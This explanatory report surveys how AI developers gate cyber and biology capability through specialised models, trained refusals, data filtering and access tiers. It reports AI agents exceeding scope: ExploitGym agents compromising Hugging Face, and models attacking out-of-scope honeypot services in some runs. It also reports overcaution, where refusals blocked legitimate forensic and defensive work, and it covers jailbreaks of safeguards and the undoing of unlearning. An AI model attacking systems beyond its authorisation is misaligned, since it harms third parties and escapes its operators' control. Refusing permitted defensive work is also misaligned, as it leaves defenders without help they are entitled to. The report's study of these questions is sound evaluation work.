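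The computing budgets were also unequal. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, and GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer and use more tokens, the units of text in which usage is counted. The extra reasoning may have helped it on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, Sol solved tasks with fewer tokens. GPT-5.6-Cyber still trailed Sol there when OpenAI doubled the number of turns, but the gap narrowed, which suggests that the Cyber model had been running out of turns on some tasks it could solve.

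OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost on the report-writing test because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. The score combines the severity of the flaws, a working demonstration and the quality of the report, so a model could be equally good at finding flaws and still lose. The weaker reports are a drawback, though, for a team that has to persuade a software maintainer to fix something.

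The Cyber model's advantage seems to have been fairly narrow. It won on ExploitGym but not on ExploitBench, which is harder because it leaves more of the browser's defences on and gives the model less information about the flaw. OpenAI says the improvement over Sol covers "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", and it kept both models at High, the level below Critical in its safety framework. The Next Web concluded that the specialist was better at the narrow offensive task but not uniformly better at the wider job.

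OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software and found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine. The first was in V8's compiler, which skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat the position as valid, letting an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The second flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox that normally contains such damage. Google fixed the compiler flaw, CVE-2026-15903.

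This was difficult, original work, and Google's fix confirms that the problem was real. But the result doesn't show how much the retraining added, because OpenAI did not report giving Sol the same assignment. Early customers' accounts don't isolate the effect of the retraining either. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off work. He credited better reasoning about exploits and also praised the reduction in unnecessary refusals.

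### Astra and stronger trained refusals

OpenAI trained the public version of GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model of September 2026, to refuse more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of cyber safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection and disruption of abuse. The company had concentrated on the classifiers for GPT-5.6, but for Astra it put more effort into the model itself, using new training techniques to make the refusals harder to get around.

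On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These figures are not comparable with the completion rates, because jailbreaks are designed to defeat refusals. Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests in the August test, so trained refusals can stop nearly every plain request and still be much weaker against someone trying to get past them.

OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from users the company assesses as higher risk, so two people could send the same question and get different answers.

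Astra far outperformed Sol on ExploitBench, scoring 100% without production safeguards compared with Sol's 78.5%, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI says Astra's results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. An ordinary subscriber could not have reproduced the score because the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

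The perfect score also overstates Astra's skill on new flaws. ExploitBench uses known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The Indian Express gives Astra's knowledge cut-off as 30 April 2026, so public reports of those flaws should not have been in its main training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze, puts the model's score on the replacement at 39%.

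Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two tests may measure different things. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the replacement by how often a model achieved arbitrary code execution. Astra still did much better than Sol on the newer flaws with far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two additional unknown flaws during the test.

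An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular also supports this. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. The difference was smaller on short, isolated tasks, many of which both models already did well. Irregular also tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which the company describes in *FrontierCyber* as a benchmark of real systems with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Astra found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

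From Sol to Astra, OpenAI's general model became more capable at cyber work, while its public version became harder to persuade to do that work. OpenAI says in its safety summary that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers requests of all kinds, but in cybersecurity the company expected the launch safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, including for legitimate defenders.

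### Whether GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra when Astra tries

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If that is true, the retraining made the model more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

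The reported scores, all from OpenAI's own tests, support the claim to different degrees.

| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteExploitBench, tasks completed | 95% | Refused every task | Not reported |
| Web penetration testing, recall | 40.3% | 32% | Not reported |
| ExploitGym | 48.5% | 42.4% | 32.1% |

The widest gap, on RemoteExploitBench, is the least useful for judging skill. The benchmark targets business software such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue. Astra's result is therefore evidence only of its trained refusals. With the same access, it had attempted ExploitBench and scored 100%, so Astra, like Sol, refuses only some exploit work. RemoteExploitBench also appears to be small. OpenAI said GPT-6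 Cyber failed only one task, which implies about 20 tasks if each counted once.

Astra clearly attempted at least some of the web penetration testing. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes this as black-box testing, in which the model has no access to the source code. GPT-6 Cyber's recall, the share of known flaws it found, was 40.3%, and Astra's was 32%. The gap could be a real difference in skill. But the scores alone can't rule out that the two were equally good whenever they tried and that Astra refused about a fifth of the work, which would also give it 32% (79.4% of 40.3%).

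Refusals could also explain the gap on ExploitGym. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score at its September launch as 42.4%, about six points below GPT-6 Cyber's in November. Astra would score that much lower if it refused one task in eight and matched GPT-6 Cyber on the rest. The scores also come from announcements two months apart, and OpenAI may have changed the test conditions in between.

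OpenAI answers this objection directly by stating that GPT-6 Cyber also does better where Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI has the records to check this, but a reader would need Astra's refusal count and each model's success rate on the tasks neither refused. The claim also covers only "most" tasks, so Astra presumably did as well or better on some. GPT-6 Cyber is probably somewhat more skilled, since OpenAI trained it specifically for this work, but the published scores do not establish how large the gain is. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted at the launch that independent verification was limited.

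ExploitGym scores from before August do not belong in this comparison because OpenAI moved the test that month to a new internal implementation in more secure, isolated environments. It did so after agents taking ExploitGym compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June figures for GPT-5.5-Cyber come from the older version, so the change may explain part of the gap between them and the later scores.

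### Gains from the general model

OpenAI described GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score as a 51% relative improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber, an increase of 16.4 percentage points. Astra, the new general model, had already scored 10.3 points above GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the three scores are comparable, more than 60% of the improvement came with the general model, and the remaining 6.1 points came from the cyber training, through added skill or fewer refusals. Astra outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber despite being much more likely to refuse, so the more permissive model was not the more capable one.

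The risk ratings follow the same pattern, with the specialised variant rated the same as its base model in both generations. GPT-5.6-Cyber and its base model, Sol, were both rated High. Press reports said that OpenAI had raised the Cyber line from High to Critical in November, but the new version's base model, Astra, was already rated Critical, so the change need not mean that the specialised training made the model more dangerous.

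OpenAI's largest numbers for GPT-6 Cyber combine even more effects. According to ETV Bharat, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, while Sol built 166 exploits with the same testing system. That is nearly six times as many, but Sol is a general model from the previous generation, so the ratio includes the advance from Sol to Astra, the cyber training and any difference in refusals. A count for Astra with the same system would have been more useful.

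The Firefox results have firmer outside support, although they don't isolate the effect of the retraining either. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. Help Net Security quotes Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that several generations of leading models had already helped harden the code. This suggests that GPT-6 Cyber found flaws that earlier models had missed, but he did not say whether Astra was one of those models.

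### Accepting a task and staying within its limits

Retraining a model to refuse less could also make it careless about other limits. A penetration tester, for example, wants a model that attacks only the systems it has permission to attack. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and of acting against their instructions.

OpenAI uses honeypots, tempting targets outside the assigned task, to test whether a model will carry out unauthorised attacks. In the ExploitGym version, the model could exploit an out-of-scope service. International Business Times reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added the instructions it uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope every time. Evidently, a model can be willing to carry out authorised attacks without being willing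 to carry out unauthorised ones.

Some of this restraint may also come from the base model. In September, OpenAI reported a honeypot test that used ExploitGym's hardest tasks and ran without production safeguards. Sol went after the off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That test was different from November's, so comparing Sol's 56% with GPT-5.6-Cyber's 5.51% cannot show that the cyber training made Sol more careful. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

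General models have kept improving since GPT-6 Cyber appeared. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that it had expected no model released that year to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra, with its cyber guardrails off, succeeded in all 12 attempts, while Sol failed every time. The article gives no result for GPT-6 Cyber on that network, so a Daybreak Red customer cannot tell from it whether the specialised model is still stronger.

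## Versions that are less capable

Less capable versions would do a task badly even without safeguards, whereas a filter or a trained refusal hides ability that a model still has. Some are smaller or older models that a developer sells alongside its best one. A developer can also try to keep an otherwise strong model weak in one field by leaving material out of its training or by training it to forget. The gap between two models is fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a particular skill, because a well-hidden skill and a missing one produce the same low score.

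### How far the weaker models trail

Anthropic has published enough cyber scores with safeguards off to compare three of its models. The figures below come from its system cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a general-purpose model at half the price. The third model, Opus 4.8, is the older one that answers Fable's flagged cyber requests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
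|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | Not run | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a flaw that at least crashes the program | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Firefox 147: gain at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: build a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

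The gap depends on the stage of the attack. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by less than six percentage points at reproducing known flaws, but by almost 80 at building Firefox exploits. After gaining partial control in the Firefox test, Mythos 5 finished the exploit 98% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had clearly attempted most of these tasks, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

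The table's OSS-Fuzz figure for Opus 4.8 is uncertain. Anthropic reported in June that the model scored above zero on 61.5% of the targets, but in July gave 38.5% for what appears to be the same result. The two numbers add up to 100%, so one report has probably swapped the successes and the failures. If the lower figure is right, Opus 4.8 is also well behind at finding flaws without guidance.

The UK AI Security Institute found no clear gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", in eight of ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos 5 did so in six of ten. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they were inside. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker probably has less need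 for the difficult exploit work at which Mythos 5 excels. A weaker model may therefore be as dangerous as a stronger one to a badly defended target.

Differences in biology are smaller, at least on tests of knowledge. On VCT, a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic recorded 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8, both more than twice the experts' average of 0.221. Opus 4.7, which is older than both, beat Mythos 5 on one long virology task, 0.82 to 0.77. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower score to its shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earned marks, and does not consider the score a sign of a real loss of ability.

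Mythos 5's advantage is clearer in research. In blind comparisons, scientists at Anthropic preferred its molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. It also showed better judgement when predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. When given potentially misleading public data, Opus 4.8 performed worse than its own baseline, while Mythos 5's performance held steady.

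OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as three models: Sol, the flagship, and the smaller and cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Models with the same rating can still differ in capability, since one can be well above the High threshold without reaching Critical. On a test of completing a difficult task without overwriting the user's data, where refusals should matter little, Sol scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32.

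A cheaper model in a new family may be about as good as the previous flagship. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports scores that give a rough idea of what a generation adds in biology. On a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge by the evaluation group SecureBio, Sol without guardrails scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.7%. The article describes only Sol as guardrail-free, so refusals by GPT-5.5 could account for some of the gap.

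In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna but kept using the July versions in some of its products. Two scores for "Sol" may therefore belong to different models.

### Why a weaker model may answer

Fable 5 passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic justifies this in terms of uplift, meaning help that a person could not have got elsewhere. Opus 4.8 was already on general sale, with its own safeguards. A harmful request is no less harmful when Opus 4.8 answers it, but the attacker gains nothing they couldn't have had by choosing that model themselves.

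The fallback also makes a cautious filter more tolerable. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to Opus 4.8. People doing that work get an answer from a good model instead of a refusal.

This reasoning works only if the weaker model is weaker at the dangerous part of the task. Axios describes Opus 4.8 as unable to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That is roughly right for browser exploits, but too strong for cyber work in general. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 reproduced most of the known flaws in CyberGym and completed about a quarter of the multi-stage attacks. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that Fable gives no uplift on cyber tasks *relative to Opus 4.8*, which leaves open how much Opus 4.8 helps.

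These differences may explain why Fable's flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 while its flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 still has important limitations in long, autonomous research projects, where the company expects models to pose the greatest biological risk. But Opus 5 built working exploits in over half of the Firefox trials, so using it as the cyber fallback would have given users much of the capability the filter was meant to withhold.

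OpenAI similarly lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a Sol prompt on a less capable model. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI also adapts the safeguards to each model's abilities. For Sol and Terra, but not Luna, it lists new classifiers that monitor the model's activations.

### Trying to hold back cyber skill

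While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also tried to reduce the model's cybersecurity capabilities more than its other capabilities. Opus 4.7 was the first model the company released after starting Project Glasswing in April 2026. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". In that statement, Anthropic does not claim that the efforts worked.

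The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded from Anthropic's system card that Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same in cybersecurity. Anthropic's efforts to limit cyber capability may have partly succeeded, since general progress usually brings some cyber progress with it. The efforts may also have had no effect, if the rest of the training happened to add little hacking skill. To find out which, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without those efforts.

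Even if efforts to reduce its cyber skill had some effect, Opus 4.7 kept enough to complete most of the short tasks in Anthropic's automated jailbreak tests.

Anthropic described a more modest policy for the next two models in the Opus line, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks but did not claim to have removed existing skill. Opus 5 was still far better than Opus 4.8 at building Firefox exploits, which Anthropic attributes to the model becoming more capable in general. This is plausible because much of exploit writing is reading unfamiliar code, forming an idea of what is wrong and testing it repeatedly, and a model also learns these skills from ordinary programming.

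Leaving out specialised practice therefore seems to delay cyber skill rather than prevent it. The most capable models have kept their lead so far. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. But a developer that relies on a general model staying weak at exploits has to retest the model's exploit skills with every release.

### Removing knowledge

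Biology may be a better subject in which to limit a model's knowledge, because a model is less likely to pick up specialist facts about viruses from learning to program. A developer can use data filtering, which removes documents on a subject before training, or unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model.

To test filtering properly, researchers have to train models from scratch, with and without the documents that the filter removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon.

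The filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with hardly any of these terms passed the filter, and they made up more than 90% of the training data. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, could then review the rest and restore the harmless ones.

The researchers compared a strong version of the filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage, which contained more specialised and instructional text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

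To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. They trained the models only until the models could score 50%. The filtered models had much less of the targeted knowledge than the unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress the same knowledge in a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. The team combined this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and then trains the model not to give them. Filtering was about as effective as these methods on ordinary tests, so a user asking questions would have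 had little reason to think that one model had never learned the subject and another had learned it but stopped showing it.

### Recovery as a test of absence

O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. The researchers report that people can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps or fewer.

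This suggests that we can tell an absent ability from a suppressed one by measuring how much further training or information the model needs before the ability returns. The need for explicit training, which is the criterion in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, is too loose by itself because almost any ability will appear with enough training. The best comparison is a model that never had the ability. If a model that has supposedly forgotten a subject relearns it from the same text in a tenth of the steps that the comparison model needs, it had probably kept most of what it knew.

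Quick recovery suggests suppression because a short burst of training contains too little information to teach a whole subject. The evidence is stronger if the model can then answer questions about facts that were not in the new text, since it must have known them already. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, argue that later training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They think it typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes the capabilities seem to have changed until further training revives them.

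Slow recovery during retraining is limited evidence that an ability was erased, because the speed depends on the quality of the attempt as well as on the model. Different texts or a better training method might have restored the ability sooner. Some protective training may only make a model harder to retrain, without erasing anything. An ability can also resist retraining and still appear in response to an unusual prompt.

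O'Brien and colleagues' test was demanding, but its 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the text used to train each model, so it does not show how well the filtered models would resist someone with a much larger budget. The best reason to believe that these models lacked the knowledge is that the researchers knew what was in the training data, and the slow recovery is consistent with this. For most commercial models, only the developer knows what was in the training data, and usually only the developer can retrain the weights.

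The experiment also used models that were small by current standards and had not been trained as chatbots. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material that the filter left in. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so even a very low score would not show how well a model could help with a long practical project.

### What a filtered model can still do

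Filtering removes facts from a model, but not its ability to read and reason about new ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A filtered model may therefore be considerably more dangerous with internet access than without it.

Circuit breaking helped here because it acts on how a model handles harmful text, whatever its source. The researchers recommend using it alongside filtering, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add classifiers that check search results, as Anthropic does for Fable. Nobody can enforce such a check on an open-weight model, because anyone can download and modify it. Filtering is most useful for these models,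 since the downloader cannot simply switch it off.

Filtering mainly hurts people with good reasons to need the missing knowledge. The strong filter removed almost twice as many final-stage documents as the weak one, so the classifier had judged nearly half of the flagged documents acceptable. Even a perfectly accurate filter would remove useful science. WMDP-Bio's topics include research on viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. When Anthropic explained its biology safeguards for Fable, it gave the design of such vectors as an example of work that could help patients or help someone create a dangerous virus. Filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, but it could still make a model less useful to gene-therapy researchers.

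Data filtering also fits poorly with access tiers. Anthropic can turn off Fable's biology classifier for a vetted laboratory and leave it on for everyone else. If the model had never learned the biology, Anthropic would have to train a second version for the laboratory or supply the missing material in each prompt.

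## Who may use the less restricted versions

Filters and retrained versions suit access tiers because a developer can keep one capable model and decide how much of it each customer may use. OpenAI and Anthropic base that decision largely on identity. A customer proves who they are and describes their security work, and the company assigns a tier to their account, so the same request can succeed on one account and fail on another. The companies check identity because a penetration tester and a thief may ask for the same exploit, but only the tester has the system owner's permission.

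### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

In August 2026 OpenAI split its access for vetted defenders, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals and organisations can join either tier if OpenAI approves them and their work is authorised.

OpenAI recommends Blue, which lifts the system-level filters, as the starting point for most defenders. It suits work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red, which needs separate approval, is for teams that develop exploits, do advanced vulnerability research or carry out red teaming, which means simulating an attack on an organisation with its consent. Red customers call their model in the API by an alias. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default model for that alias, so a later change of default could give customers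 a different model under the same name.

Customers approved for Red do not always get the newest model. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers. It opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Each tier leaves some restrictions in place. Blue does not affect a model's trained refusals. Red customers get a model that refuses much less, but OpenAI limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do.

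OpenAI also verifies identities and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, every individual account in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, so a thief cannot get into an approved account with a stolen password alone. OpenAI strongly encourages customers of its coding tool, Codex, to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, but does not require it. For GPT-6 Cyber, the company added further identity requirements and, The Vanguard USA reports, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

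Restrictions can also be tighter depending on who the user is. For example, Astra refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI considers higher risk. These users may not know why they get more refusals than a colleague, and a test run from one account may not represent what other people get.

Public bodies are among the approved users. OpenAI lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. CERT Polska, the Polish incident response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. After MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

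Some people benefit from the Cyber models without applying for access. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes a partner programme that lets approved companies, such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Cisco, build the models into their own products and services.

### Anthropic's move from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first gave access to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own and open-source systems for flaws, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

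In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. About a week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. This is less contradictory than it seems, because Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it launched Fable with filters that gave up much of the precision.

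Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. According to Cycode, a security company that joined, members could do high-risk dual-use work that was normally blocked, but Anthropic still blocked uses with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the company was merging the Cyber Verification Program with Glasswing. The new programme has three tiers, and Glasswing members move into the highest. The table also shows how Claude Opus 5.5 performed on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks, under each tier's filters.

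| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Code review, patching, sorting alerts | No application | No limit | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | 34 of 50 |
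| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | 67.6% with no safeguards |

The model was the same throughout, so differences in the filters account for essentially all of the rise from 0 to 34. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the filters stopped every trial at the first prompt without access, and stopped none under Red Team Access. The last figure in the table comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which equates Specialized Access with no safeguards. This slightly overstates the access, because Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier.

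The filters interrupted 46 of the 50 trials under Defense Access. Anthropic would want that result, since the benchmark consists of attacks and the tier is for defence. But the test doesn't measure how often the filters interrupt the malware analysis and incident response that the tier is meant to allow. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters still block some permitted work.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so having access to Mythos no longer means having few restrictions. For example, a bank's security team with Defense Access can use Anthropic's most restricted line of models and still be unable to run an authorised penetration test with it.

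### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists the evidence for each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, has public information about its services and can supply a recent report or client reference.

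Organisations seeking Red Team Access must also attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outbound network traffic and run background checks on staff. Anthropic's software enforces some other conditions directly. For example, if an organisation using the API exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Even the highest tier does not permit denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data or damage in the physical world. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Members also need separate approval to do security work for clients. As of December 2026, Anthropic accepted applications for services that deliver finished results, but not for products that let a client prompt the model.

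An applicant can meet the technical requirements and still be turned down. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI seems more comfortable with military users, at least for defence. Besides supplying NATO, it supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations.

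OpenAI accepts independent researchers in both Daybreak tiers, while Anthropic limits them to Defense Access. A skilled freelance penetration tester could therefore qualify for OpenAI's Cyber models but not for the Anthropic tier that covers the same work.

### Biology and Google's Argon

Approval for cybersecurity work does not extend to biology, and Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every cyber tier. If the filters block both a drug company's penetration testers and its virologists, the company would need a second approval for the virologists, through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

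AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. This is a blunter approach than Anthropic's with Fable, which anyone can use for work outside the filtered fields. People without access to Argon cannot use it at all, even for harmless tasks such as editing a letter. However, Google does not have to rely on a filter to keep the public away from Argon's most dangerous abilities.

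### The US government's part in June 2026

For some weeks in June 2026, the US government helped decide who could use the newest models. That month President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and the government had not finished the framework by the end of the month.

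On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models from all users. This was probably because an online service that does not check citizenship would struggle to exclude only foreign nationals.

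On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, while Mythos 5 remained available only to US-based organisations that the government had approved.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable, even though it had fewer filters. This may be because its return depended on knowing who its users were, while Fable's public release depended on filters that someone had reportedly got past. Identity checks can keep most people away from a dangerous capability even if the filters fail. The government may have had other reasons, such as wanting to get the stronger model back to defenders quickly.

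AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted access at the administration's request, first releasing GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing companies one by one, with no law, process or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed there was a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. Better evidence of danger would have answered Stamos's objection but not Trahan's, because it would not have given officials the authority to pick the customers.

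The government kept a smaller role afterwards, and Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with it. The June directive had also shown customers abroad how quickly they could lose access. PTI reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuellar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, discussed national control over AI at a conference in New Delhi in December. He thought countries wanted, among other things, confidence that nobody would switch off their access.

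### What refusals cost defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with the cloud model it normally used, but the model refused the forensic work. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published on the blog of Cisco's threat research group, Talos, gives this account. The agents had been running with reduced cyber refusals, so they were under fewer restrictions than the model Hugging Face first used to investigate them.

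Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for cases where safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. For example, a model may refuse to decode disguised malware or explain how an exploit works, so the analyst has to do the job by hand. Hugging Face could change models at short notice because hosting them is its business, but most security teams could not. Bianco advises these teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready.

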